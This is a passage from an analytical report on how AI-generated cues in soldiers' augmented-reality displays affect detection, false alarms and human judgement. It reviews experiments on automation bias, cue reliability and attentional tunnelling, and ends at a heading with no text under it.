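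Some common measures make false alarms easy to overlook. According to *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), research on finding small objects in thermal images mainly reports the probability of detection, which ignores false alarms. One common false-alarm measure divides the area of the false detections by the area of the image, so it can undercount small ones, such as those the size of a distant person, who may cover only a few pixels. Counting false detections per frame is more informative. At 30 frames a second, a rate of 0.01 per frame comes to 18 false detections a minute, unless the software ignores brief detections or merges repeated ones.

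High scores on standard datasets are also weak evidence. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of target recognition in radar images, found that recent methods score close to the maximum on two classic datasets, which may be too small and simple to reflect real conditions. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) uses a harder test, a new military dataset with small and partly hidden objects. But it groups tanks, cars and buses into one "vehicle" class to evaluate models trained on civilian images, so a good score would not show that a detector can tell a tank from a bus.

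### How wrong marks affect a search

The threshold rule also needs a realistic estimate of the harm a false alarm does, which may go beyond a wasted glance. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, tested how reliable marks must be before they help. They recruited 184 people and analysed results from 140 (83 students and 57 online workers). Participants clicked on every tank they could find in computer-generated pictures of grassland, with no time limit, while tank icons marked some of the objects. One group's icons missed some tanks, while the other's marked every tank but also some houses. Everyone worked at six levels of reliability (25%, 40%, 55%, 70%, 85% and 100%) and searched nine scenes without icons for comparison.

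False alarms did more harm than misses. Even a fairly small number of them made participants overlook more tanks than they did with no help, although every tank in those scenes had an icon. Overall, participants who saw false alarms were more than four times as likely to overlook a tank as those whose icons missed some tanks, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank. Missing icons never made participants less accurate than they were with no help. False alarms did the most harm at long range, where participants found it hardest to check whether an icon was right.

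Participants spent an average of 11.8 seconds on each scene. They searched for longer when more icons were missing. When there were more false icons, they searched for less time and clicked on more of the wrongly marked houses. The researchers suspect that these participants gave up. The result looks more like automation bias, which means following a machine's output without checking it adequately, than the "cry wolf" effect, in which people start to ignore an unreliable warning.

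Yet trust hardly differed between the groups, so soldiers who say they trust a display after a trial may be poor judges of whether its false alarms hurt their performance.

In the false-alarm group, reliability was the share of icons that were right, so it can be compared with the 16% in the patrol example, which is lower than any level in the experiment. However, the design exaggerates the contrast between the groups. At 25% reliability, one group had 36 tanks to find and the other had nine, and people are more likely to overlook rare targets. The participants worked at ordinary screens, with every target in plain view. Soldiers in danger would have more reason to keep searching, though Monfort and colleagues expect the effort to wear them down over a long operation.

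Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues*, studied a different error, a cue in slightly the wrong place. Thirty US soldiers (29 in the analysis) used a simulated thermal sensor on a desktop monitor and had 60 seconds to find the one person holding a rifle in a wide arc of people. Some trials had no cue. In others, the cue was exactly above the armed person or 1, 3 or 5 degrees away. Five degrees is about 17 metres at a range of 200 metres, so a displaced cue was often closer to someone unarmed than to the armed person.

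The table gives the results at the longest of three ranges.

| Cue | Average time saved compared with no cue | Trials in which soldiers found the armed person |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 21.2 seconds | 99.3% |
| 1 degree off | 18.1 seconds | 98.6% |
| 3 degrees off | 13.4 seconds | 94.9% |
| 5 degrees off | 12.9 seconds | 94.5% |
| None | n/a | 70.6% |

Even the worst cue was far better than none. At close range, every cue cut search time by about four seconds, and its displacement made little difference. Crowding made unaided search much harder. In the densest crowds at the longest range, soldiers without a cue found the armed person in only 39% of trials.

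These results seem to conflict with those of Monfort and colleagues, but the soldiers in this experiment knew that every scene contained one armed person. A cue five degrees off still narrowed the search considerably, and they could keep looking until they saw the rifle. The experiment is good evidence that a roughly placed cue can help soldiers find a gunman they know is present more quickly. It provides little evidence about false alarms, because it included no unarmed crowds and no tools that looked like weapons.

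### When misses do as much harm

Other experiments complicate the case against false alarms. But *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a study done under an Army contract, supports Monfort and colleagues. In it, 32 students kept a moving target under control while watching a gauge for faults. One group's aid gave 40 correct alerts and 32 false ones, while another's gave eight correct alerts and missed 32 faults. The group with false alerts took an average of 1.9 seconds to report a fault, compared with 0.9 seconds for the group with missed faults and 0.8 seconds for people with no aid.

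The researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is treating silence as an all-clear. Misses reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both, apparently because students who had stopped trusting the alerts also kept checking the gauge when the aid was silent.

*The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) describes an Army gunner experiment in which some people did worse with false alarms and others with missed threats. In a simulated armoured vehicle, 24 students searched for enemies while running a ground robot and answering questions. Vibrations and on-screen icons showed the direction of suspected enemies. For half the students, the cues flagged every enemy but also gave eight false alarms for every ten enemies. For the other half, the cues gave no false alarms but missed eight enemies in ten.

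Students who rated themselves as good at controlling their attention did better with the cues that missed enemies, because they searched on their own. Those with low ratings did better with the cues that gave false alarms, because they tended to follow whatever cues they received. There were only 12 people in each half, so the finding needs repeating, but the same threshold could plausibly help one member of a squad and hurt another. *Individual Differences In Human-Robot Interaction In A Military Multitasking Environment*, which covers this experiment and two others in the same series, reports that spatial ability also consistently predicted how well people found targets.

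The gunner experiment's results on civilians are a further reason for caution. Students had to report civilians, whom the aid never cued. When the robot needed only monitoring, students whose cues gave false alarms noticed 33% of the civilians on average, against 58% for the other students. The gap was smaller when the robot tasks were harder, and the effect was clearest among students with good attentional control. A low threshold might therefore help some soldiers find enemies but leave them less aware of other people.

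Wickens and Colcombe argue for accepting more false alarms in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. Student pilots did a task resembling flight control while an alert warned of possible collisions. An alert with four false alarms for every miss led to more accurate judgements and better control than one with equal numbers of each. The comparison was across two experiments, though, so differences between the groups of pilots may have contributed. Wickens and Colcombe also found no overall benefit from adding a middle warning level for uncertain cases. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* found no general difference between the effects of false alarms and misses in a simulated baggage-screening task.

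Base rates may explain part of the disagreement. More than half of the aircraft that the student pilots monitored were on a collision course, so about 72% of the two-level alerts were right even with the lower threshold. In the false-alarm conditions of Dixon and colleagues and of Chen and Terrence, 56% of alerts were right. Both rates are well above that of a patrol on which 16% of flags are right. Laboratory findings that people cope with a "false-alarm-prone" aid are therefore weak support for a low threshold in a village where almost everyone is unarmed.

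The harm from a miss also depends on whether the operator could have found the threat unaided. An operator can still see an unmarked tank in an open field but may not see a small drone approaching from behind, and one who is also steering a robot may not notice much at all. *US Army eyes developing soldier-worn drone detection gear* (Seck, 2026) reports that the Army is in the early stages of developing a light or wearable device that would alert soldiers to hostile drones. Such a device could reasonably have a low threshold, because soldiers cannot watch the whole sky and a false alert usually does little harm. For a "possible weapon" mark on a person, the evidence favours a higher threshold, particularly at long range. Monfort and colleagues suggest that if the software is not reliable enough at a distance, designers could have it mark only closer targets and tell soldiers to search for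 distant ones themselves.

### Should soldiers adjust the sensitivity?

A soldier often knows things about the base rate that the designer could not. If shots have just come from a street, or the shops there have suddenly closed, the threshold should probably fall, as the rule implies. A fixed factory setting would be wrong in many places where soldiers use it. Monfort and colleagues noted in 2018 that developers were already working on sensors with adjustable sensitivity, and accepted that one device might need different settings for different tasks.

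The main objection is that people set thresholds badly, even in easy conditions. Botzer and colleagues had 72 engineering students set the threshold for a warning light in a simulated factory. The students knew the base rate of faulty products and the exact penalty for each mistake, and they could change the setting after every ten products. When the penalty for false alarms became larger than the penalty for misses, the best threshold, expressed as a likelihood ratio, rose almost sixfold, but the students raised theirs only about 1.6-fold on average.

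Some of the students could see, for any setting they considered, how likely a product was to be faulty with and without a warning. They adjusted almost correctly to the base rate and lost less money than students without this information, but they still took too little account of costs. Botzer and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people who set their own thresholds did nearly as well as those with the best automatic setting, although they moved the threshold the wrong way about 30% of the time.

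Soldiers would have much less information to guide them. Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, find that users react strongly to false alarms and struggle to collect the information they need. In the invented example, the operator would meet about 50 false alarms per patrol but only one miss every two patrols, and he might never learn of that miss. He would have good reason to turn the sensitivity down. Monfort and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, in which a soldier who fears missing a gunman may turn the sensitivity up until false alarms make him worse at finding one. Both mistakes seem likely, perhaps in the same squad before and after an ambush.

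For marks on people, a few tested settings are probably safer than a free slider. The squad leader could choose between settings such as "quiet area" and "recent contact", and everyone in the squad would know which was in use. Each setting should come with its expected accuracy in plain numbers, such as "about 1 flag in 6 is right" and "misses 1 armed person in 20". The first number depends on the local base rate, so the unit would have to revise it as it learned more about the area. Monfort and colleagues also recommend limiting adjustment through the system's design, training or both, though they call for research on how people behave when they control the sensitivity themselves. Soldiers could not adjust presets as finely as a slider when a street changes in seconds, and only a trial with soldiers could show how much that matters.

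## Choosing how a flag appears in the soldier's view

Once the software has flagged the man at the upstairs window, the system could outline the window, point an arrow at it, show a small picture of what to look for, play a tone or make a belt vibrate. The choice matters because some cues that help the soldier find the man faster also make the soldier check less carefully what the man is holding. The clearest measurements of this effect come from students searching a room for toy blocks.

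### Showing where to look or what to look for

A mark fixed to the world stays on its object, or keeps pointing at it, as the soldier turns his head. A mark fixed to the screen stays in the same part of the lens, like a small map in the corner. A mark can also show where an object is, as an arrow does, or what it looks like, as a picture does.

*Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2022) compared these options on a HoloLens 2, Microsoft's commercial AR headset. Twenty-four people each sat facing a half-circle of 32 objects built from toy blocks and searched for one they had just seen in a picture. The cues were always right. People took an average of 4.9 seconds with a world-fixed arrow, 6.7 seconds with a screen-fixed map that highlighted the target, 9.2 seconds with a screen-fixed picture of it, and 10.2 seconds with no cue.

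The researchers explain such differences by assuming that people check objects one at a time. Without a cue, the average search time is:

a + nT/2

Here n is the number of objects, T is the time it takes to reject each one, and a is the time it takes to confirm the target and respond. The formula divides by two because people find the target, on average, about halfway through the set. An arrow leaves only one object to inspect, so the time falls to a + T. A map adds the time people need to match the highlighted spot to a real object. With a picture, the time is:

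a′ + (n − x)T/2

People still have to search, but they can skip x objects that look clearly different. They may also compare the target with the picture more carefully, so a′ can be longer than a.

For the 32 objects, the researchers estimated a at 4.6 seconds and T at 0.33 seconds. These values give 9.9 seconds without a cue and 4.9 seconds with the arrow. The estimates come from the same data, so the close match doesn't test the model, but they help explain why the picture saved so little time. If people confirmed the target as quickly with the picture as with the arrow, they skipped only about four of the 32 objects. The model also implies that an arrow saves more time in a busier scene, about 16 seconds with 100 objects.

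### When the cue is wrong

In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) then tested what happens when some cues are wrong. They analysed results from 56 psychology students, who used the same headset to search among 48 objects. Each student did 12 trials with each of the three cues and 12 without a cue. The cues were always right for 28 students and wrong on 17% of trials for the other 28, who were told that the cues might not be fully reliable.

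On the wrong trials, a similar-looking object replaced the target in the room. The arrow and the map marked this lookalike, while the picture still showed the real target. The correct response was to report that the target was absent.

Without any cue, students answered correctly 65% of the time. When the cue was right, accuracy rose to 89% with the arrow and 80% with the picture. When the cue was wrong, accuracy fell to 13% with the arrow and 43% with the picture. One sentence in the paper gives the 43% figure as 57%, but this conflicts with the paper's other numbers, including an error rate of about 60% for the same trials.

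The arrow was also about 10 seconds faster than searching unaided. The picture was about 15 seconds slower than the arrow, so it was also slower than searching unaided. In the model, with an estimated search time of 0.40 seconds per object, searching accounts for at most about nine of those 15 seconds. People probably spent the rest comparing more carefully, which would also explain why the picture misled fewer of them.

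Students sometimes noticed the errors. Those who accepted a wrong arrow took 11 seconds on average, while those who rejected one took 41 seconds and probably spent some of that time looking for a target that wasn't there.

Warden and colleagues argue that people follow an arrow fixed to the world without checking it because it is especially compelling. But when the cues were wrong, students did almost as badly with a map fixed to the screen as with the arrow. Giving people a location seems to have been enough to make many of them stop checking, and this simpler explanation fits the results at least as well.

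A soldier looking for an "armed person" already knows what a rifle looks like, so he relies less on remembering a particular object than these students did. He would also rarely have a picture of the exact person to find. The nearest equivalent would be an enlarged view of the part of the image where the software detected a rifle. This might let him see at once that the object is a curtain rail, but a blurred enlargement would give him no evidence beyond what the software had already used.

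### How reliable a cue has to be

The results make it possible to estimate when each cue is worth having. If r is the share of cues that are right, the share of correct answers is:

arrow: 0.89r + 0.13(1 − r)

picture: 0.80r + 0.43(1 − r)

The arrow improves on the unaided result of 65% when more than about 68% of cues are right, whereas the picture does so when more than about 59% are right. Above about 77%, the arrow also does better than the picture.

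| Cues that are right | Correct answers with arrow | Correct answers with picture | Most accurate option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 25% | 49% | No cue (65%) |
| 50% | 51% | 62% | No cue (65%) |
| 70% | 66% | 69% | Picture |
| 83% | 76% | 74% | Arrow |
| 95% | 85% | 78% | Arrow |

This calculation assumes that people's accuracy on correct cues and on wrong cues stays fixed as reliability changes. That is doubtful when reliability is far from the 83% the experiment tested. People who often see wrong arrows will probably check more, so they would reject more wrong arrows than the table assumes and also hesitate over more correct ones.

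The crossover is also uncertain because each student saw only two wrong cues of each type, or 56 per type across the group. If the picture's figure were 36% instead of 43%, the crossover would be 72%. It would be 80% if the figure were 50%, and 83% if the stray 57% were correct.

In the invented patrol, 16% of flags were right with the original detector and 49% with the better one. If soldiers behaved as these students did, both figures would be too low for either cue to help. The comparison is rough, because a soldier can often dismiss a mark on a passer-by at a glance, whereas the lookalikes in the experiment were deliberately hard to tell apart. Still, it suggests that an arrow marking possible weapons could do harm at a reliability that a buyer might accept.

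The table also counts every error equally, although firing at the wrong person is far worse than taking too long to recognise the right one. Suppose that accepting a wrong cue is k times as bad as failing to accept a right one. Compared with the picture, the arrow prevents 9 errors per 100 right cues and causes 30 more per 100 wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice only when:

0.09r > 0.30k(1 − r)

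| Harm of accepting a wrong cue, compared with failing to accept a right one | Share of cues that must be right before the arrow is better |
|---|---|
| Equal | 77% |
| 5 times as bad | 94% |
| 10 times as bad | 97% |
| 25 times as bad | 99% |

This treats every error on a correct cue as a delay or a missed chance. The paper doesn't report how many of those errors involved picking the wrong object, which would be more serious.

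However, the picture slows the search. At 70% reliability, it would prevent about three errors in every 100 searches but add a total of 25 minutes, or roughly nine minutes for each error prevented. The average delay of 15 seconds per search is too long when a drone arrives in twelve seconds. It may be worthwhile for a sentry watching a distant building, if the alternative is a greater risk of shooting a man who is only carrying a curtain rail.

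The arrow suits drones and gunfire, where a wrong glance does little harm. For a possible weapon, a designer could use an arrow to direct the soldier's eyes to the window, then show the enlarged image before any label appears. This might combine the arrow's speed with the more careful check that the image allows, but it needs testing, because a soldier may have made up his mind by the time the image appears.

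Newer work has tested pairs of cues, though both cues in each pair gave a location. *Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing* (Warden, Dawkins and Johnson, 2025) analysed data from 35 people who searched a wide virtual landscape while wearing a HoloLens 2. Some cues gave a general direction, others marked the exact spot, and pairs did both. Reliable single cues saved about four seconds compared with no cue. Across reliable and unreliable cues, people were slightly faster with pairs than with single cues (6.0 seconds against 6.8) and made slightly fewer errors (5.0% of trials against 7.4%). Pairs helped most when the target lay outside the person's initial view.

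When a pair of cues was wrong, both pointed to the same wrong place, so comparing them could not reveal the error. The wrong cues in this experiment also pointed to empty ground, which should be easier to reject than something that looks like the target. In a related set of three experiments, *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) found that people were slightly more likely to follow a wrong pair of cues than a single wrong cue.

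In most of this research, the experimenters decide in advance which cues will be wrong. *Beyond the Wizard of Oz* (Raikwar, Mifsud and colleagues, 2024) used a real machine-learning detector instead, and its wrong cues also often misled people. The problem is therefore less likely to come from scripted errors being unnatural.

### What soldiers overlook beside a cue

Even a correct cue can do harm if the soldier fixes on what the display marks and overlooks the rest of the scene, which is called attentional tunnelling. In 1980, Fischer, Haines and Price noticed a similar problem in pilots using head-up displays, who sometimes failed to take in the symbols and the outside world together.

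The US National Research Council's 1997 report *Tactical Display for Soldiers* examined a helmet display for infantry in the Army's Land Warrior programme. It weighed how the display could improve a soldier's picture of the wider battle against how it could reduce his awareness of his immediate surroundings.

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested the problem for the Army a year later in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*. Eight civilians and eight military personnel wore glasses that simulated a helmet display and searched for tanks, soldiers and mines in hilly terrain shown on the walls of a small room. The display cued every tank, half of the mines and none of the soldiers.

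The scene occasionally also contained a nuclear device within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The researchers gave the device higher contrast than the other targets and told participants that reporting it took priority. Participants found it 72% of the time when it was near an uncued soldier, but only 53% of the time when it was near a cued tank. They found almost all the tanks and soldiers.

Part of this gap may have another explanation. Each trial ended when the participant reported one object, and the cue led people to the tank quickly. Some may have reported the tank before looking anywhere else, which would have ended their search before their attention could narrow. The cued and uncued targets were also different kinds of object, because the tanks always had cues and the soldiers never did. Early stopping and narrowed attention would both leave the device unreported, but they need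 different remedies. Training soldiers to finish a scan after finding the first threat could help with early stopping, while fewer or fainter marks would better address narrowed attention.

The experiment only weakly supports fixing symbols to the world. Participants found the nuclear device more often with world-fixed symbols than with screen-fixed ones, but the difference was statistically clear only when the device was near an uncued soldier. For mines, the two formats produced no reliable difference in speed or accuracy. Yeh and colleagues also warned that a symbol drawn over a target could hide the details a scout needs to identify it.

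Later studies by the same group suggest that tunnelling depends partly on how reliable the cue is. In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000), 16 military personnel looked for camouflaged targets while also matching the terrain to other information. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, a dissertation from the same year (Yeh, 2000), reported that cues helped people find expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones, and that the size of this effect varied with the cue's reliability. Improving a detector could therefore also give soldiers less reason to look beyond its marks.

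A handheld screen doesn't cover the scene but forces the soldier to look down. *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) compared helmet-mounted and handheld displays in two experiments that varied the precision of the cues and the amount of information displayed. According to Warden and colleagues' 2022 summary of this group's studies, cues on a helmet display helped more than similar cues on a handheld one. The overlay also made small, uncued targets harder to detect, but this harm was smaller than the benefit. Armies therefore have a reasonable case for putting urgent cues on the lens and leaving detailed maps and messages on a tablet.

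A 2025 study found a similar effect outside the laboratory, although in civilians. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* tested drivers on real roads with an AR display on the windscreen. Drivers became worse at detecting things around them when the task on the display demanded more visual attention, and they were especially likely to overlook things near the centre of their view. A soldier may therefore miss a man he is almost looking at, and a test that only measures gaze direction would wrongly count the man as seen.

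### Clutter, sound and touch

A mark can hide more of the scene than its designer expects. A man 1.8 metres tall, seen from 200 metres away, is about half a degree high in the soldier's view. A label three degrees wide would cover about 10 metres of street at that distance, enough to hide the people on either side of him. A thin outline, with a short line leading to a label in an empty part of the view such as the sky, would hide much less.

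The number of marks in view matters as well as their size. *On the Go with AR* (2025) describes an experiment in which people walked along a path and searched for real and virtual objects. With more virtual objects in view, they were less aware of uncommon things in their surroundings. Uncommon things are often what a patrol most needs to notice, so it is sensible to limit the number of marks even if every mark is correct. Soldiers also need a quick way to remove all the marks.

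Moving marks away from the centre clears the view but makes them slower to read. In the 2022 toy-block experiment, people averaged 6.5 seconds with cues in the centre and 7.3 seconds with cues about 15 degrees lower. Most of this difference came from the picture, which people used 2.2 seconds faster when it was in the centre. They were no faster with the more complex map in the centre, probably because it covered more of the room. In the 2023 experiment, which used a smaller map, position had no overall effect. On this evidence, a small arrow can go near the centre, while a map belongs lower down or on another device.

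Designers also have to choose whether to show symbols to one eye or both. Yeh and colleagues found that people detected cued targets faster when both eyes saw the symbols, possibly because the symbols looked brighter. A one-eye display, however, leaves the other eye with a clear view. In an earlier night-vision study they describe, people walking by moonlight found more human targets with one-eye goggles than with goggles that showed the same image to both eyes. Showing different functions in different ways may therefore work better than applying a single rule to all of them.

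Sound and touch can warn a soldier without covering any of the scene, but neither is precise enough to replace a visual mark on a person. If a belt had eight vibrating motors spaced evenly around the waist, each would cover 45 degrees, or about 160 metres at a range of 200 metres. The soldier would know roughly which way to turn but not which window to watch.

This makes touch a good first alert for a drone approaching from behind, followed by an arrow once the soldier has turned. The benefit of pairing a general cue with a precise one supports this arrangement, although both cues in those pairs were visual. Chen and Terrence's gunners received vibrations and on-screen icons together, so the results don't show how much the vibrations helped. Tones are also harder to use in combat, where gunfire can drown them out and soldiers already have to listen to the radio and to each other. If the same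 pulse means both "drone" and "possible weapon", soldiers may start reacting to it before they know which it is, so the most urgent hazards should have their own signal.

### Stating confidence and saying "unknown"

The display could also tell the soldier how far to trust a flag. The simplest method is to print the detector's score, but this could mislead him. The man at the window scored 0.60 but had only a 1.5% chance of being armed, so a label reading "armed person, 60%" would overstate that chance by a factor of 40.

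A figure based on local results would be more useful, but the unit would need enough flags that someone has checked to calculate it, and nobody can check every person a patrol passes. A designer could instead use a dashed outline for weak evidence and a solid one for strong evidence. Soldiers can read line styles faster than numbers, but they may come to treat every solid outline as a confirmed enemy. Wickens and Colcombe's finding that a middle warning level brought no overall benefit is another reason to test the idea before adopting it.

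Some direct evidence supports telling people how reliable an aid is. A combat identification aid sends a signal to a target, and a friendly soldier's transponder answers it. If no answer comes, the aid displays "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) gave 24 people such an aid in a simulated identification task. They varied its reliability and told half of them how reliable it was.

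Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their decisions to it more appropriately than those who didn't. People who trusted the aid's answers more also relied on them more, but their beliefs about its reliability did not correlate with how much they relied on it. Showing soldiers a reliability figure can therefore help, but it doesn't guarantee that each soldier will act on it. The experiment was small, and the aid checked for a friendly signal, which is a simpler task than recognising a weapon in an image.

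The label "unknown" is accurate, but how likely it is to mark an enemy depends on who is present. Suppose a squad meets 20 friendly soldiers, 10 enemies and 70 civilians, and one friendly transponder in ten has failed. The aid would label the 82 people without a working transponder "unknown", and only 12% of them would be enemies. With no civilians present, it would label 12 people "unknown", and 83% would be enemies. A soldier used to the second setting could assume in the first that an "unknown" person is probably an enemy, and shoot a civilian.

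An AR display needs more than one way to express uncertainty. "No friendly signal" means the equipment detected no signal from friendly forces, while "object unclear" means the software examined an image and could not classify it. Both are safer than "unknown", which a frightened soldier may read as "probably hostile". Neither should appear in the colour used for threats.

Marking everyone the software cannot classify would quickly fill the lens in a market. The display could hide the "unclassified" labels until the soldier selects a person. It could use a separate sign for areas its sensors cannot cover, such as light shading over a closed window that blocks the thermal camera. The soldier would then know that the lack of a flag there does not mean the area behind the glass is clear.

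## How soldiers lose independent judgement and how to measure it

If the operator in the village accepts the flag on the man at the window, he may have studied the man's hands first, or he may have read "armed person" and looked no further. The squad hears the same report over the radio in both cases. An army that counts on soldiers to catch the software's mistakes needs to know whether they still can, and their judgement can fail in several ways:

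- The soldier follows a flag without adequately checking the evidence (automation bias).
- He checks the evidence but starts from the machine's answer and stays too close to it (anchoring).
- He never looks at a doorway that the display left unmarked.
- After months of using the display, he is worse at finding threats without it.
- Everyone in the squad makes the same mistake because they all see the same marks.

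Most of the evidence comes from students, survey participants and doctors. Although doctors don't work under fire, they are a useful comparison because they also search images for small, rare and dangerous things, and researchers can usually find out later who was right.

### Following bad advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people flew a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and they answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes, but they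 did not know that its opinions were random.

| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 US adults |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

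The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people changed their identification in 68% of disagreements with an expressive humanoid and 65% of disagreements with a machine that gave its verdict in a text box. Of these designs, the text box is most like a label on an augmented-reality display.

These figures are easy to overinterpret. Participants rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100, and those in the online experiment thought the robot was better at the task than they were. It is sensible for someone who is unsure to switch to the answer of an adviser he believes is better. But the participants had no evidence for that belief, because nobody told them who had been right. Soldiers are often in the same position, since they rarely learn whether a man they passed was armed. However, a soldier can usually look again, whereas these participants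 had to remember a symbol that had disappeared.

Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures, and call for tests on people with relevant expertise. It is mildly reassuring that their participants were less willing to abandon a judgement that a building held civilians than a judgement that it held enemies.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as their own country's or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten rounds. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described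 the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If the pattern holds for soldiers, those who have had a single briefing on the headset may be the most likely to change their answers on its advice. Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

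The 23% counts changes towards right advice as well as wrong advice, so it is not a rate of automation bias. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many of them had little independent judgement to lose.

Trained professionals also follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82% to 46%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use.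 The figures also compare good advice with bad advice, so they do not show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone.

### Ignoring good advice

Soldiers can also reject a machine's correct output, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected this under extreme stress. A squad that has seen fifty false alarms on one patrol has a better reason to ignore the next flag, but ignoring it may be just as wrong.

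Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the nine-country survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%, after adjustment for practice scores, background in AI and other differences.

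The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The comparison group responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Armies would want soldiers to respond like the cadets, provided the description is true. In this experiment the description was no help in judging the advice, which was equally likely to be wrong either way. The transponder study by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands is better evidence that an honest warning helps, because its participants were told the aid's real reliability.

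The experiment cannot separate the effect of the cadets' training from other differences between the groups. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with (77% correct during practice, against 52%), and they took the survey three years later than the comparison group. They were also volunteers at a desk, with no experience of combat.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, about the same as the comparison group, and conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias. The 44% figure is doubtful. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, and they report 516 such rounds. But 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, so about 524 of these rounds included AI advice. They therefore seem to have counted nearly all of them, even those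 in which the cadet was already right and had nothing to change.

The dermatology study *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) had 46 doctors answer questions alone, then again after seeing a language model's answer with its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors who were wrong at first accepted the model's correct answer 64.3% of the time. When the model was wrong, doctors who had been right kept their answer 64.6% of the time, which means they gave up a correct answer in about a third of these cases.

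The cited sources affected both kinds of error. Doctors who thought at least one source supported the model's wrong answer kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The numbers are small, and doctors already persuaded by the answer may have judged the sources more generously. Still, an enlarged image beside a flag could mislead a soldier in the same way if it shows a curtain rail that looks like a rifle.

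### Anchoring and unmarked threats

Anchoring is easiest to measure when the answer is a number. Suppose a soldier thinks there are four people in a building, the display then says ten, and he reports seven. Researchers calculate the weight he gave to the advice as:

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

The weight a soldier gives to the display's advice is w = (F − I) / (A − I), where I is his initial estimate, A is the advice and F is his final estimate. If he first estimates 4, the display shows 10 and he settles on 7, w is (7 − 4) / (10 − 4), or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean he ignored the display, and 1 would mean he adopted its answer. Moving halfway is sensible if the display is about as accurate as he is and used different evidence. It is a mistake if the display is less accurate or has only processed the same blurred image he is looking at.

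In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier one, and its influence grew under time pressure. Experts with more professional experience relied on it less. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after bad advice. Time pressure did not make these errors more common but did make them larger, which is a concern for soldiers who have only seconds to decide. Some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency between answers given two weeks apart, which a second round without the AI would have measured.

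Sánchez describes an experiment that, unlike those above, tested what happens when the machine fails to mark something. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but its result fits the finding by Dixon and colleagues that people assume nothing is there when an aid gives no alert. On patrol, this failure is also harder to notice than a wrong flag, because soldiers who miss a gunman cannot report him.

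### Losing skill through disuse

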